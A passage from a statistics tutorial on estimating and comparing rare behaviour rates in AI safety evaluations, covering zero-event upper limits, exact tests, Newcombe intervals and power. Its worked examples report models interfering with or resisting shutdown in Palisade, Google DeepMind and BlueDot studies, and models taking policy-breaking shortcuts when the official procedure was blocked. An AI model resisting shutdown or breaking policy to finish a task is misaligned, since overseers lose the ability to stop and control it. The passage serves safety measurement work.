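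This multiplication also assumes that all million uses repeat the tested condition. In Google DeepMind's case, every use would have to be the same maths exercise with the same shutdown warning and the same carefully worded instructions. Real uses vary, and the test puts no limit on the rate in situations it didn't include. If 99% of uses resemble the test, the rate could be 0.3% among those and up to 100% among the other 1%, so the overall rate could be as high as 1.3%. More trials of the original prompt would reduce only the 0.3%.

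In the shutdown studies, Palisade and Google DeepMind both tried to make the same priority clear in their instructions, but only Google DeepMind's wording produced a result with no resistance. According to Google DeepMind, some resistance remained after Palisade clarified its instructions. When the Google DeepMind team ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's prompts.

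### What a prior changes

With 15 events in 100 trials, the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave almost the same interval. With no events, the choice matters much more. These are the rates below which 95% of the updated distribution lies:

| Result | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.19% |

The uniform prior has the same effect as one extra clean trial, so it gives nearly the same upper limit as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior puts extra weight near 0% and 100%. A clean run removes the weight near 100% but leaves the weight near 0%, which lowers the limit by about a third. Winkler and colleagues show that symmetric priors with even more weight at the extremes can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that none of these priors should be called "noninformative" when the count is zero.

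They propose using a prior based on actual knowledge. For the contrast agent, they start from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 clean patients, the upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives. Both calculations use the same patients, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Such a prior is reasonable when the new drug closely resembles a well-studied one. A safety researcher who used one would have to defend the claim that the new model or prompt resembles the old one, which is often what the experiment was meant to test. A report should therefore give the Clopper-Pearson limit first, followed by any Bayesian limit and its prior.

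Winkler and colleagues also object to treating an upper limit as an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson share this concern in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* and propose 0.4/n as a best guess after zero events, which would be 0.4% for BlueDot's 100 trials. But their own example shows the danger of relying on a single number. A hospital with a 1% risk of death changes its procedure and sees no deaths in 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they read as a reduction in risk. Even if the change had no effect, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no deaths in 50 patients.

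### "Eliminated" and other wordings

Google DeepMind's summary says that resistance "vanishes" when the instructions are clear, and BlueDot's write-up says the clarified prompts fully eliminate it. Taken literally, both statements mean that the underlying rate is zero, which no number of trials without resistance can establish. "Never" is ambiguous because it can refer to the trials that were run or to anything the model would do. Gemini resisted in none of the 1,000 trials under the clarified instructions, but it might still resist in further trials.

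Both write-ups add caveats later. BlueDot notes that resistance could re-emerge. Google DeepMind's team says it doesn't claim that the instructions are generally robust, and finds it plausible that the behavior would return in a modified environment or that a large enough sample would contain some exceptions.

The upper limit quantifies the worry about sample size. Exceptions could occur in up to 0.3% of trials without making a clean run of 1,000 very surprising. With a prior, the team can also estimate the chance of seeing an exception in further trials. In another 1,000 trials of the same condition, the chance of at least one exception would be 50% under the uniform prior and 29% under the Jeffreys prior. In another 10,000 trials, it would be 91% and 70%. No such calculation can address the worry about a modified environment.

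The team had evidence besides the count. When Gemini failed to comply under the earlier wording, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress, and the clarified instructions removed that reason. Such an explanation, if it is good, can justify believing that the rate is well below 0.3%. The report should then present the explanation as an argument about causes, since the count alone doesn't support the lower figure.

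Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 "display no IC behaviour in this run", where IC (instrumental convergence) is their label for the shortcuts. That wording stays within the evidence, and the Wilson intervals in their chart show the upper limit on each rate. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a study of software that turns plain English into engineering models, reports no failures in 604 cases. It puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the tested mixture and notes that the result does not extend to arbitrary inputs.

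Google DeepMind's result could take the same form: "With clarified instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to request the next problem immediately in 0 of 1,000 trials (one-sided 95% upper limit, 0.3%, for this prompt and environment)." BlueDot's result could be reported as "0 of 100, upper limit 3%", with no standard error. The claim that the clarified prompts reduced the interference rate from the earlier 15% is separate and requires comparing the two counts.

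## Test whether two rates differ

BlueDot's participant saw interference in 15 of 100 trials with the earlier prompt and in none of 100 with the clarified prompts. If both conditions had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would occur in about one experiment in 29,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Most comparisons of rare behaviors are much closer, and the choice of test can then determine whether the difference is statistically significant.

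The methods below assume independent trials, as the intervals for a single rate did.

### The score test

If two conditions share one underlying rate, the best estimate of it is the pooled rate p̄, which is all the events divided by all the trials. The score test divides the observed difference by the standard error that the pooled rate implies:

z = (p̂₁ − p̂₂)/√(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value below 5%. Squaring z gives Pearson's chi-squared statistic, so the chi-squared test in most statistics packages is the same test. The test assumes that z approximately follows a bell curve. *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018) gives the usual rule of thumb that every cell of the table should have an expected count of at least five.

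The test is more reliable than that rule suggests when the groups are the same size. Suppose both underlying rates are 3% and each condition has 100 trials, so the expected count is only three events per condition. The test then gives a false positive in 4.5% of experiments, close to the intended 5%.

The score test gives too many false positives when events are rare and the groups differ greatly in size. Comparing one event in 100 trials with one in 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.044, although two events are too few to support any conclusion. If both underlying rates are 0.2%, groups of 100 and 1,000 produce false positives 8.3% of the time, always with the higher observed rate in the smaller group. Anyone who repeats a large study with far fewer trials should therefore avoid the score test when events are this scarce.

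### Fisher's exact test

R. A. Fisher's test avoids the bell curve by taking the total number of events as given and asking how chance would divide them between the conditions. Suppose one condition has no events, the other has five, and each has 100 trials. If the rates are equal, the probability that all five events land in the second condition is

(100/200) × (99/199) × (98/198) × (97/197) × (96/196) = 3.0%

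The opposite split is just as extreme, so the p-value is 5.9%. With six events it is 2.9%. Zero against five is therefore not significant at the 5% level by Fisher's test, but zero against six is. This holds for any two equal groups of at least 25 trials each, so it is a quick way to check a claim that an intervention "eliminated" a behavior.

Fisher's test never exceeds its stated false-positive rate, but it is usually too strict. A handful of events can split between two groups in only a few ways, so the p-value can take only a few values, and 5% is usually not one of them. In the example with two rates of 3% and 100 trials each, the false-positive rate is 1.1%. This strictness makes the test miss real differences. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals built from Fisher's test are also too conservative.

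### Unconditional tests

Nobody running a safety experiment fixes the total number of events in advance. SciPy's *Fisher's exact test*, a page of documentation for the Python library, explains that the test is conservative for this reason and suggests one that R. D. Boschloo proposed in 1970. Boschloo's test works in three steps:

1. Calculate Fisher's p-value for every possible pair of counts, and mark the pairs whose p-value is no larger than the observed one.
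2. Pick a common underlying rate and add up the probabilities of the marked pairs.
3. Repeat for every possible common rate and report the largest total.

Boschloo's test is called unconditional because it doesn't hold the total number of events across the two groups fixed. Like Fisher's exact test, it keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, and its p-value is never higher than Fisher's. In SciPy's example, seven of 22 people who took a drug developed altitude sickness, compared with 17 of 22 who took a placebo. The one-sided p-value is 0.0029 by Fisher's test and 0.0015 by Boschloo's.

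The choice of test can also move a result across the 5% significance threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, discuss a trial of epinephrine in children with cardiac arrest. Seven of 34 children survived for 24 hours on the standard dose, and one of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.054, and an unconditional exact test gives 0.028.

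Yates (1984) defended Fisher's test with a card game in *Tests of Significance for 2 x 2 Contingency Tables*. Suppose someone deals five cards from each of two shuffled packs and bets that the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. The probability of winning is about 5.5% before any cards are seen. Once the dealer reveals how many of the ten cards are red, it is 10.3% if five are red, 2.4% if four or six are red, and zero for totals such as two. Yates thought a test should use that information, as a sensible gambler would. On this view, the complaint that the test is too strict comes from treating 5% as a fixed boundary, a practice Yates also rejected.

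That is a good reason to print the p-value itself instead of "significant" or "not significant". But many readers of safety experiments use 5% as a boundary, and for them a test with an actual false-positive rate of 1% requires more trials than necessary. Boschloo's test is the better default when events are few, and it is easy to run with free software.

### Newcombe's interval for the difference

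A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be. The textbook interval does, by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, with

standard error = √(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂)

The Wald interval for the difference between two rates has the same faults as the Wald interval for one rate. With no events in either condition, it shrinks to a single point at zero. Fagerland and colleagues found that in small samples its coverage was usually between 92% and 94%, and lower for rates below 5%.

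Robert Newcombe's method starts from the Wilson interval for each rate, written *l* to *u*, and combines the relevant halves:

lower end = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

upper end = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

The lower end of the interval is calculated from the distance between the first rate and its lower confidence limit, and between the second rate and its upper limit, because the true difference would be smaller than the observed one if the first rate were really lower or the second really higher. Fagerland and colleagues recommend this interval for samples above 30. It can be slightly too narrow in smaller samples, and they advise at least 40 trials per group when both rates are close to zero. For BlueDot's two prompts, the interval for the reduction is 8.2 to 23.3 percentage points.

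These are the results for a clean run of 100 trials against another 100 trials with a few events:

| Events | Score test | Fisher's test | Newcombe interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 4 | p = 0.043 | p = 0.12 | −0.4 to 9.8 points |
| 0 against 5 | p = 0.024 | p = 0.059 | 0.3 to 11.2 points |
| 0 against 6 | p = 0.013 | p = 0.029 | 1.1 to 12.5 points |

Researchers who run all three methods and report the most convenient result will get more false positives than the chosen method's stated error rate implies. They therefore need to name the method before they see the counts.

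### Did BlueDot replicate Palisade's rate?

BlueDot's rate was 15% in 100 trials, lower than the 23.4% in 1,000 trials that its write-up lists for Palisade. The pooled rate is 249/1,100, or 22.6%, which gives a standard error of 4.39 points for the difference. The 8.4-point gap is 1.91 standard errors.

| Method | Result | Difference at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval | 0.9 to 15.9 points | Yes |
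| Score test | p = 0.056 | No |
| Newcombe interval | −0.3 to 14.7 points | No |
| Fisher's test | p = 0.060 | No |

Fisher's test has two versions. The p-value in the table is the sum of the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the observed one. Yates preferred to double the smaller tail, which gives a p-value of 0.066.

BlueDot's write-up is too generous in calling the difference "not unexpected" given the smaller sample. Even with that sample size, a gap this large in either direction would appear in only about one pair of experiments in 18 if the two underlying rates were identical.

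The Bayesian comparison that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples more strongly favors a real difference. It draws random values from the updated distribution for each rate and counts how often one exceeds the other. With uniform priors, the probability that BlueDot's underlying rate was lower is about 97%. However, those priors give no weight to the possibility that the rates are exactly equal, which deserves some weight in a replication with the same code.

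The 100 trials were too few to determine whether the two rates differ. BlueDot's underlying rate could have been almost 15 points below Palisade's or about the same. If it was lower, the counts don't show why. One possible reason is that the model changed, since Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that the behavior of models and their providers can change over time. The replication did achieve its main purpose, which was to confirm that o4-mini interferes with shutdown under this prompt in a sizable share of trials.

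### Overlapping intervals

Overlapping intervals do not show that two rates agree, though readers often compare rates this way. For example, BlueDot's interval of 8% to 22% and Palisade's of 20.9% to 26.1% overlap by about a percentage point.

Two rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. For example, the 95% Wilson intervals for 30 events in 1,000 trials and 50 in 1,000 are 2.1% to 4.3% and 3.8% to 6.5%, which overlap, but the score test gives a p-value of 0.022. When two rates have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only when the rates differ by 3.92 of those standard errors. A difference of 2.77 is enough for significance at the 0.05 level, because the two estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions. Requiring separate intervals is therefore like requiring a p-value of about 0.006.

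Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence that the rates differ, but overlapping intervals don't show whether they do. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* is a good example of how to report this. It gives a Wilson interval for each model's score, warns readers not to treat overlap as a formal comparison, and uses Newcombe's method for differences.

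### Significant in one model, not in the other

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a small follow-up on the condition in which the official procedure cannot succeed. They tested the two Gemini models three times each on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, for 18 runs per condition. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, a task-specific rule in the prompt, and an official way to report that the work was blocked.

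For 13 of 18 runs against 4 of 18, the score test gives a p-value of 0.003 and Fisher's test gives 0.007. Newcombe's interval for the reduction runs from 17 to 70 percentage points. Each control very probably helped on these tasks, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The interval treats the 18 runs as repetitions of one condition, although they came from six combinations of model and task.

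The researchers sensibly reran the uncontrolled condition instead of reusing the benchmark's original count. They had picked these models and tasks for their high rates, and such rates tend to be lower when measured again.

They also report that the controls appeared to work better on Gemini 3.1 Pro than on Gemini 3 Flash. With the task-specific rule, Pro went from 7 of 9 to 1 of 9 (Fisher's test, p = 0.015) and Flash from 6 of 9 to 3 of 9 (p = 0.35). Each p-value tests the reduction in one model, so neither tests whether the rule works better on Pro than on Flash. That requires comparing the two reductions, which are 67 points and 33 points. Applying Newcombe's construction a second time gives an interval from −22 to 81 points for the difference between them, so the data don't show that the models responded differently. The result for the policy reminder is borderline. Pro fell to 0 of 9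 and Flash only to 4 of 9, and the lower end of the corresponding interval is almost exactly zero.

This mistake is common, and *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) is devoted to it. A later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), shows that even results with very different p-values may not differ significantly. P-values of 0.2 and 0.005 correspond to 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors. If they come from two identical experiments, the estimates differ by 1.53 times the standard error of either one. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as that of either estimate, so the difference is 1.08 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.28.

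Anyone who claims that an intervention helps one model more than another should test the difference in effects directly. Comparing every pair among ten models also requires correcting for the number of tests.

### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

Blocking the official procedure in *Instrumental Choices* raised the shortcut rate from 4 of 210 trials to 37 of 210. One can describe this increase as a difference of 15.7 percentage points, a ratio of 9.3, or an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio divides one condition's odds by the other's.

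| Comparison | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% against 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.02 |
| 4/210 against 37/210 | 15.7 points | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| 4/18 against 13/18 | 50 points | 3.3 | 9.1 |

NCSS's *Two Proportions*, a statistics-software manual, explains that the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates when both rates are low. In the last row, the odds ratio is nearly three times as large as the ratio of the rates. Readers tend to take "odds ratio of 9" to mean "nine times as likely", so odds ratios are best used only in regressions where the model requires them.

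The difference between two rates and their ratio are useful for different practical questions. A drop from 2% to 1% and a drop from 40% to 20% have the same ratio, but the second prevents 20 times as many events in the same number of uses. A ratio alone can also make very little data sound alarming, since two events in one group and one in another of the same size is a doubling.

Ratios of small counts are very imprecise. Fagerland and colleagues recommend Koopman's interval, which extends the logic of the score test to ratios. For counts of 37 and 4, the interval runs from 3.5 to 24.6. In the epinephrine trial, where one count was a single survivor, the estimated ratio is 7 and Koopman's interval runs from 1.2 to 43. One exact method gives an upper limit of 181.

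Koopman's method also works when one count is zero. For BlueDot's clarified prompts, it gives an upper limit of 0.25 on the ratio of the two rates. The data therefore support the claim that these prompts cut o4-mini's interference rate by at least three quarters, which is more useful than saying they eliminated interference.

### Paired trials

Sometimes each outcome in one condition has a natural partner in the other, as when two models each attempt the same set of scenarios once. McNemar's test uses these pairs. It ignores pairs with the same outcome on both sides and looks only at those that differ. If *b* pairs show the behavior only in the first condition and *c* only in the second, then

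z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

If the conditions are equivalent, each differing pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 161 cancer patients before and after a further round of treatment. The number in complete remission rose from 65 to 75. Sixteen patients entered complete remission and six left it, so z = (16 − 6)/√(16 + 6) = 2.13, with a p-value of 0.033. Treating the two counts as if they came from separate groups of patients would give a p-value of 0.26, because variation between patients would hide the change.

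An exact version calculates the p-value directly from the coin-toss probabilities. It gives 0.053 here, but it is too strict. The authors prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail and gives 0.035. In their comparison of 9,595 situations with equal rates, the mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5%, and the exact test's averaged only 2%.

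Pairing helps only if paired trials tend to have the same outcome. In the shutdown test, trial 17 under one prompt has no connection to trial 17 under another, so pairing them would not help. Pairing can help when the same scenarios provoke the behavior in both conditions. Even then, it doesn't remove the need for events, because a rare behavior leaves few pairs whose outcomes differ. If all the differing pairs favor the same condition, the exact test needs six of them for significance and the mid-p test needs five.

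### Showing that two rates are the same

A high p-value is weak support for a claim of no difference, since a tiny experiment will almost always produce one. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is small. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test, separately in each direction, whether they can rule out a difference larger than the margin. With both tests at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

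If BlueDot had set a margin of 5 points for agreeing with Palisade, the replication would have failed the equivalence test, because the 90% Newcombe interval for the gap runs from 1.3 to 13.8 points. The replication also did not show a difference at the 5% level, so calling the rates "consistent" would hide that the result is inconclusive.

Drug trials often use a one-sided version, called a noninferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. A safety team could do the same for a new model. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* notes that earlier comparisons of methods gave conflicting results on whether the textbook interval is good enough for this test, so the team should choose both the method and the margin in advance.

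The margin needs particular care for rare behaviors because a few percentage points can be larger than the rate itself. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took shortcuts in 4 of 210 trials both with and without being told that success was critical. If the trials were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would be plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, and the interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about a third to three. The identical counts therefore don't rule out that higher stakes doubled the rate.

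In Google DeepMind's largest experiment, which used the clarified instructions, Gemini's count was 0 of 1,000 in each condition, with and without the threat of replacement by a newer model. The 90% interval for the difference is ±0.27 percentage points, so under those instructions the threat changed the rate by less than a third of a percentage point, if at all.

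## Choose how many trials a claim of difference needs

In *Instrumental Choices*, telling models that success was critical left the number of shortcuts unchanged at 4 of 210. If the higher stakes had doubled the underlying rate from 1.9% to 3.8%, an experiment of that size would have shown a significant difference only about 21% of the time. Researchers can calculate this probability before running any trials, and doing so often changes the experiment they decide to run.

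### Power and the smallest difference of interest

The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. "Detects" here means that the chosen test gives a p-value of 5% or less. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90% power. At 80%, one experiment in five misses a real difference of that size.

Power is always calculated for a particular pair of rates. With 100 trials per condition, an experiment will almost certainly detect a rise from 5% to 30% and will almost certainly miss a rise from 5% to 6%. Someone therefore has to decide the smallest difference worth detecting. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), a guide for heart surgeons, calls this the minimal clinically relevant difference and points out that a statistician can't supply it. The same is true of safety experiments. A team considering a safeguard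 that slows down every request might only care whether it at least halves the rate, while a team checking whether a new model is worse than the old one might want to detect a much smaller change.

### The formula

For two conditions with the same number of trials, the usual formula for the number needed in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two underlying rates, p̄ is their average, and *z* is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

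The 1.96 term in the formula is the score test's significance threshold, 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly at the threshold, about half of all experiments would fall short of it. The *z* term puts the true difference 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, so 80% of experiments pass. Both standard errors shrink with the square root of *n*, and solving for *n* gives the formula.

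For 5% against 10%, the average rate is 7.5%. The calculation goes:

1. 1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) = 0.730
2. 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.312
3. (0.730 + 0.312)² = 1.086
4. 1.086 / 0.05² = 434.4, so 435 trials per condition

These are the rounded results for other pairs of rates, at the two-sided 5% level:

| Rates | Trials per condition, 80% power | Trials per condition, 90% power | Expected events at 80% power |
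|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 31,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 3,100 | 23 and 46 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 | 1,030 | 8 and 23 |
| 2% and 5% | 590 | 790 | 12 and 29 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,160 | 10,900 | 408 and 489 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 | 1,970 | 74 and 110 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 580 | 22 and 44 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 190 | 7 and 21 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 270 | 20 and 40 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. For example, distinguishing 5% from 7.5% takes 3.4 times as many trials as distinguishing 5% from 10%. The factor is slightly less than four because the count of occurrences varies less at a rate of 7.5% than at 10%.

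The lower the base rate, the more trials it takes to detect a given ratio between two conditions. Detecting a doubling takes 200 trials per condition from a base rate of 10%, 2,320 from 1%, and 23,500 from 0.1%. Whatever the base rate, the experiment needs 20 to 24 events in the lower-rate condition and about twice as many in the other (last column), and rarer events take more trials to collect. For low rates, the number of trials needed per condition to detect a doubling is about 23.5 divided by the lower rate.

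The opposite is true of absolute differences. Detecting a three-point gap takes 590 trials per condition when the rates are 2% and 5%, but about 4,360 when they are 50% and 53%, where chance variation is greatest. General advice about test sizes therefore applies poorly to rare behaviors. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a three-point difference in average score, but a three-point drop in a behavior that occurs in 3% of trials would eliminate it.

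Raising power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more trials, and raising it from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows the same pattern for repeated runs of AI agents, where detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%.

The formula gives the number of usable, independent trials needed. If the team expects 5% of runs to crash before the warning appears, it should divide that number by 0.95. If trials share prompts or scenarios, it should multiply the number by the design effect. A study with many comparisons needs a stricter significance level and therefore more trials.

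### What a fixed number of trials can detect

Often the budget or an existing benchmark fixes the number of trials. Researchers can then turn the formula around and ask how large a difference they could detect. If one condition has an underlying rate of 5%, these are the higher rates that the other would need for 80% power:

| Trials per condition | Other rate needed | Experiment of about this size |
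|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | The follow-up on two Gemini models in *Instrumental Choices* (18 runs) |
| 100 | 17% | BlueDot's conditions |
| 168 | 14% | One model in *Instrumental Choices* |
| 500 | 9.6% | Google DeepMind's conditions for o3 and o4-mini |
| 1,000 | 8.1% | Google DeepMind's conditions for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The 20-trial figure is rough because the formula uses a normal approximation. With 100 trials per condition, the experiment is likely to detect an increase only if the behavior becomes more than three times as common.

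Reductions from a low rate are even harder to detect, since the rate can't fall below zero. Suppose a new prompt eliminates a behavior that occurred in 5% of trials. With 100 trials per condition, Fisher's exact test would give a significant result only 38% of the time, because significance requires at least six events under the old prompt when there are none under the new one. Reaching 80% power takes about eight expected events under the old prompt, which means 160 trials per condition at a rate of 5% and 790 at 1%. Detecting a partial reduction takes more trials.

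Most public safety tests are too small to reliably detect a halving of a 1% rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculated the power of eight widely used test sets for that comparison. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, had 23% power. The largest set, with 2,100 questions, had 59%. These figures assume a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction. A two-sided test would lower the 59% to about 47%, and reaching 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts for each model. Only 299 prompts, if none produces a harmful answer, are enough to put a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on a single model's rate. A test large enough to support a claim that one model is fairly safe can therefore be far too small to support a claim that it is safer than its predecessor.

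Some papers on model behavior now report how large a difference they could have detected. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that agree with users too readily, used 200 trials per group for each model and reports that this gives 80% power to detect a Cohen's *h* of 0.28 or more. Cohen's *h* measures the difference between two rates on a transformed scale, where chance variation is about the same at every rate. An *h* of 0.28 could mean 5% against about 13%, or 50% against 64%. Cohen's *h* is convenient for planning, but readers will find the pairs of rates easier to judge.

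The same paper also reports an "achieved power" of over 99% for its pooled comparison, calculated from the difference it had just observed. This figure adds little, because power calculated from an experiment's own result is only a transformation of its p-value (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*). A result with a p-value of exactly 5% always has an "achieved power" of about 50%, however many trials produced it. The difference used in a power calculation should come from outside the experiment being assessed.

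### Check the plan with exact power

The formula approximates the power of the score test, so a team that plans to use the stricter Fisher's test will have less power than the formula indicates. Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, which works for any test:

1. Choose the two underlying rates and the number of trials per condition.
2. Draw a random event count for each condition from the binomial distribution.
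3. Run the planned test on the two counts.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and record how often the test is significant in the correct direction.

That share is the power, and with 10,000 repetitions its standard error is at most half a percentage point. The method requires only a way to generate fake data, so it also works for designs with no simple formula, such as trials spread over many prompts.

For two plain counts there is no need for random numbers. One can add up the binomial probabilities of all the pairs of counts that the test would call significant. With 100 trials per condition, this gives:

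| Rates | Formula | Score test, exact power | Fisher's test, exact power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 38% | 37% | 19% |
| 1% and 10% | 80% | 85% | 77% |
| 5% and 17% | 78% | 81% | 73% |

The formula's predicted power is close to the score test's in every row. In the first row, though, Fisher's test has only half the predicted power, so an experiment planned with the formula but analyzed with Fisher's test could have far too few trials. As a rough correction, the team can add 2/|p₁ − p₂| trials per condition, which is 40 more for 5% against 10% and 200 more for 1% against 2%.

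Boschloo's test recovers some of the lost power without adding trials. According to *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software*, the free program G*Power can calculate power for Fisher's test and for an unconditional exact test, so a team can check its plan without writing code.

Each of these calculations needs a guess at the base rate, which may be wrong. Card and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for a range of plausible values, and Hickey and colleagues advise using the largest number of trials that any scenario requires. Comparing 5% with 10% would need 435 trials per condition, but if the base rate turned out to be 2.5% and the intervention still doubled it, the experiment would need about 900 per condition.

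### Unequal groups

Replications often compare a small new sample with a large published one, as BlueDot did with its 100 trials and Palisade's 1,000. The large sample can only partly make up for the small one.

The standard error of a difference includes a term, p(1 − p)/n, for each group. Adding trials to the larger group shrinks only that group's term. When the two rates are similar, groups of 100 and 1,000 trials give the same precision as two groups of 182. Even if the larger group grew without limit, the comparison would be only as precise as one with 200 trials in each group.

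With 100 new trials, BlueDot's comparison had 80% power only if o4-mini's underlying rate had fallen by about half, from Palisade's 23.4% to about 12%. The required fall would have been about the same even if Palisade had run a million trials. If BlueDot had run 1,000 trials, a fall to 18% would have been enough for 80% power.

For a fixed total number of trials, an equal split between the two groups is close to the best choice. Dividing the 1,100 trials into two groups of 550 would have reduced the standard error of the difference from 4.4 points to 2.5. BlueDot's participant didn't have that option, because Palisade's trials already existed and only new ones cost anything. Using a published sample is a sensible way to save money if the new group is large enough. As a rule of thumb, it needs at least half the number in the table, however large the published sample is.

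### Why small studies exaggerate

When power is low, the differences that reach significance tend to overstate the true difference. Suppose a safeguard halves a rate from 10% to 5%, and many laboratories each test it with 100 trials per condition. According to the exact binomial probabilities, 27% of them would get a significant reduction from the score test. Among those laboratories, the average observed reduction would be 9.5 percentage points, nearly twice the true reduction of 5 points.

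The significance threshold causes this. If the safeguarded condition shows the expected five events, the other condition needs at least 13 events for a p-value below 5%. The smallest significant reduction is then eight percentage points, so a laboratory that correctly measures a five-point reduction cannot report it as significant.

Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured the effect for differences between averages, such as blood pressure in two groups of patients. They simulated enough trials at each level of power to produce about 500,000 significant results:

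| Power | Average significant estimate, relative to the true difference |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.86 times |
| 20% | 2.12 times |
| 50% | 1.41 times |
| 80% | 1.13 times |

The safeguard example fits this pattern. When power was below 30%, fewer than 5% of the significant estimates in the right direction were within 25% of the true value. At 80% power the exaggeration is tolerable, which is a good reason to use the 80% convention even for researchers who don't care much about significance.

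Published figures for exaggeration can be much larger. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, who proposed measuring it in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), gave an example with 6% power in which significant results were on average 9.7 times too large and 24% had the wrong sign. Their measure ignores the sign of the estimate, so a large effect in the wrong direction adds to the exaggeration. Jaksic and colleagues object that this overstates the bias. At 10% power, their own measure gives 2.86, compared with 4.74 for Gelman and Carlin's. The two nearly agree by 50% power, so the choice of measure matters only for experiments with very low power.

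An exaggerated result can also leave the next experiment with too few trials. If a laboratory accepts the 9.5-point reduction, it might plan a follow-up to distinguish 5% from 14.5%, for which the formula gives 152 trials per condition. The real difference is five points, so that follow-up has only 38% power. It will probably fail to detect the difference, and people will say that the finding did not replicate. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same sequence in medicine, where a drug that first seems to cut a risk by 35% really cuts it by 8%. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) reviews several decades of warnings against using effects from preliminary studies in power calculations. A pilot run can still help estimate the base rate, but the difference used in the calculation should be the smallest one that would matter.

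Low statistical power has been a problem in language-model research for years. Card and colleagues collected published comparisons on GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tests, and predicted each comparison's power from the typical size of improvements and how often good models give the same answers. Only 46% were likely to have had at least 80% power. In one of their worked examples, two models take a 500-question test, agree on 90% of the questions, and truly differ by two points. Power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

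Picking the top entry in a ranking has a similar effect to picking significant results. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. They estimated that luck in the selection of tasks inflated the leading score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, so the typical gain was smaller than the estimated inflation. They tested their correction on 14 benchmarks by choosing the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

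The exaggeration comes from selective publication, so it largely disappears when researchers publish every comparison they planned, significant or not, with its interval. Estimates from small studies are imprecise, but they are about right on average if publication didn't depend on the results.

### What the trials cost

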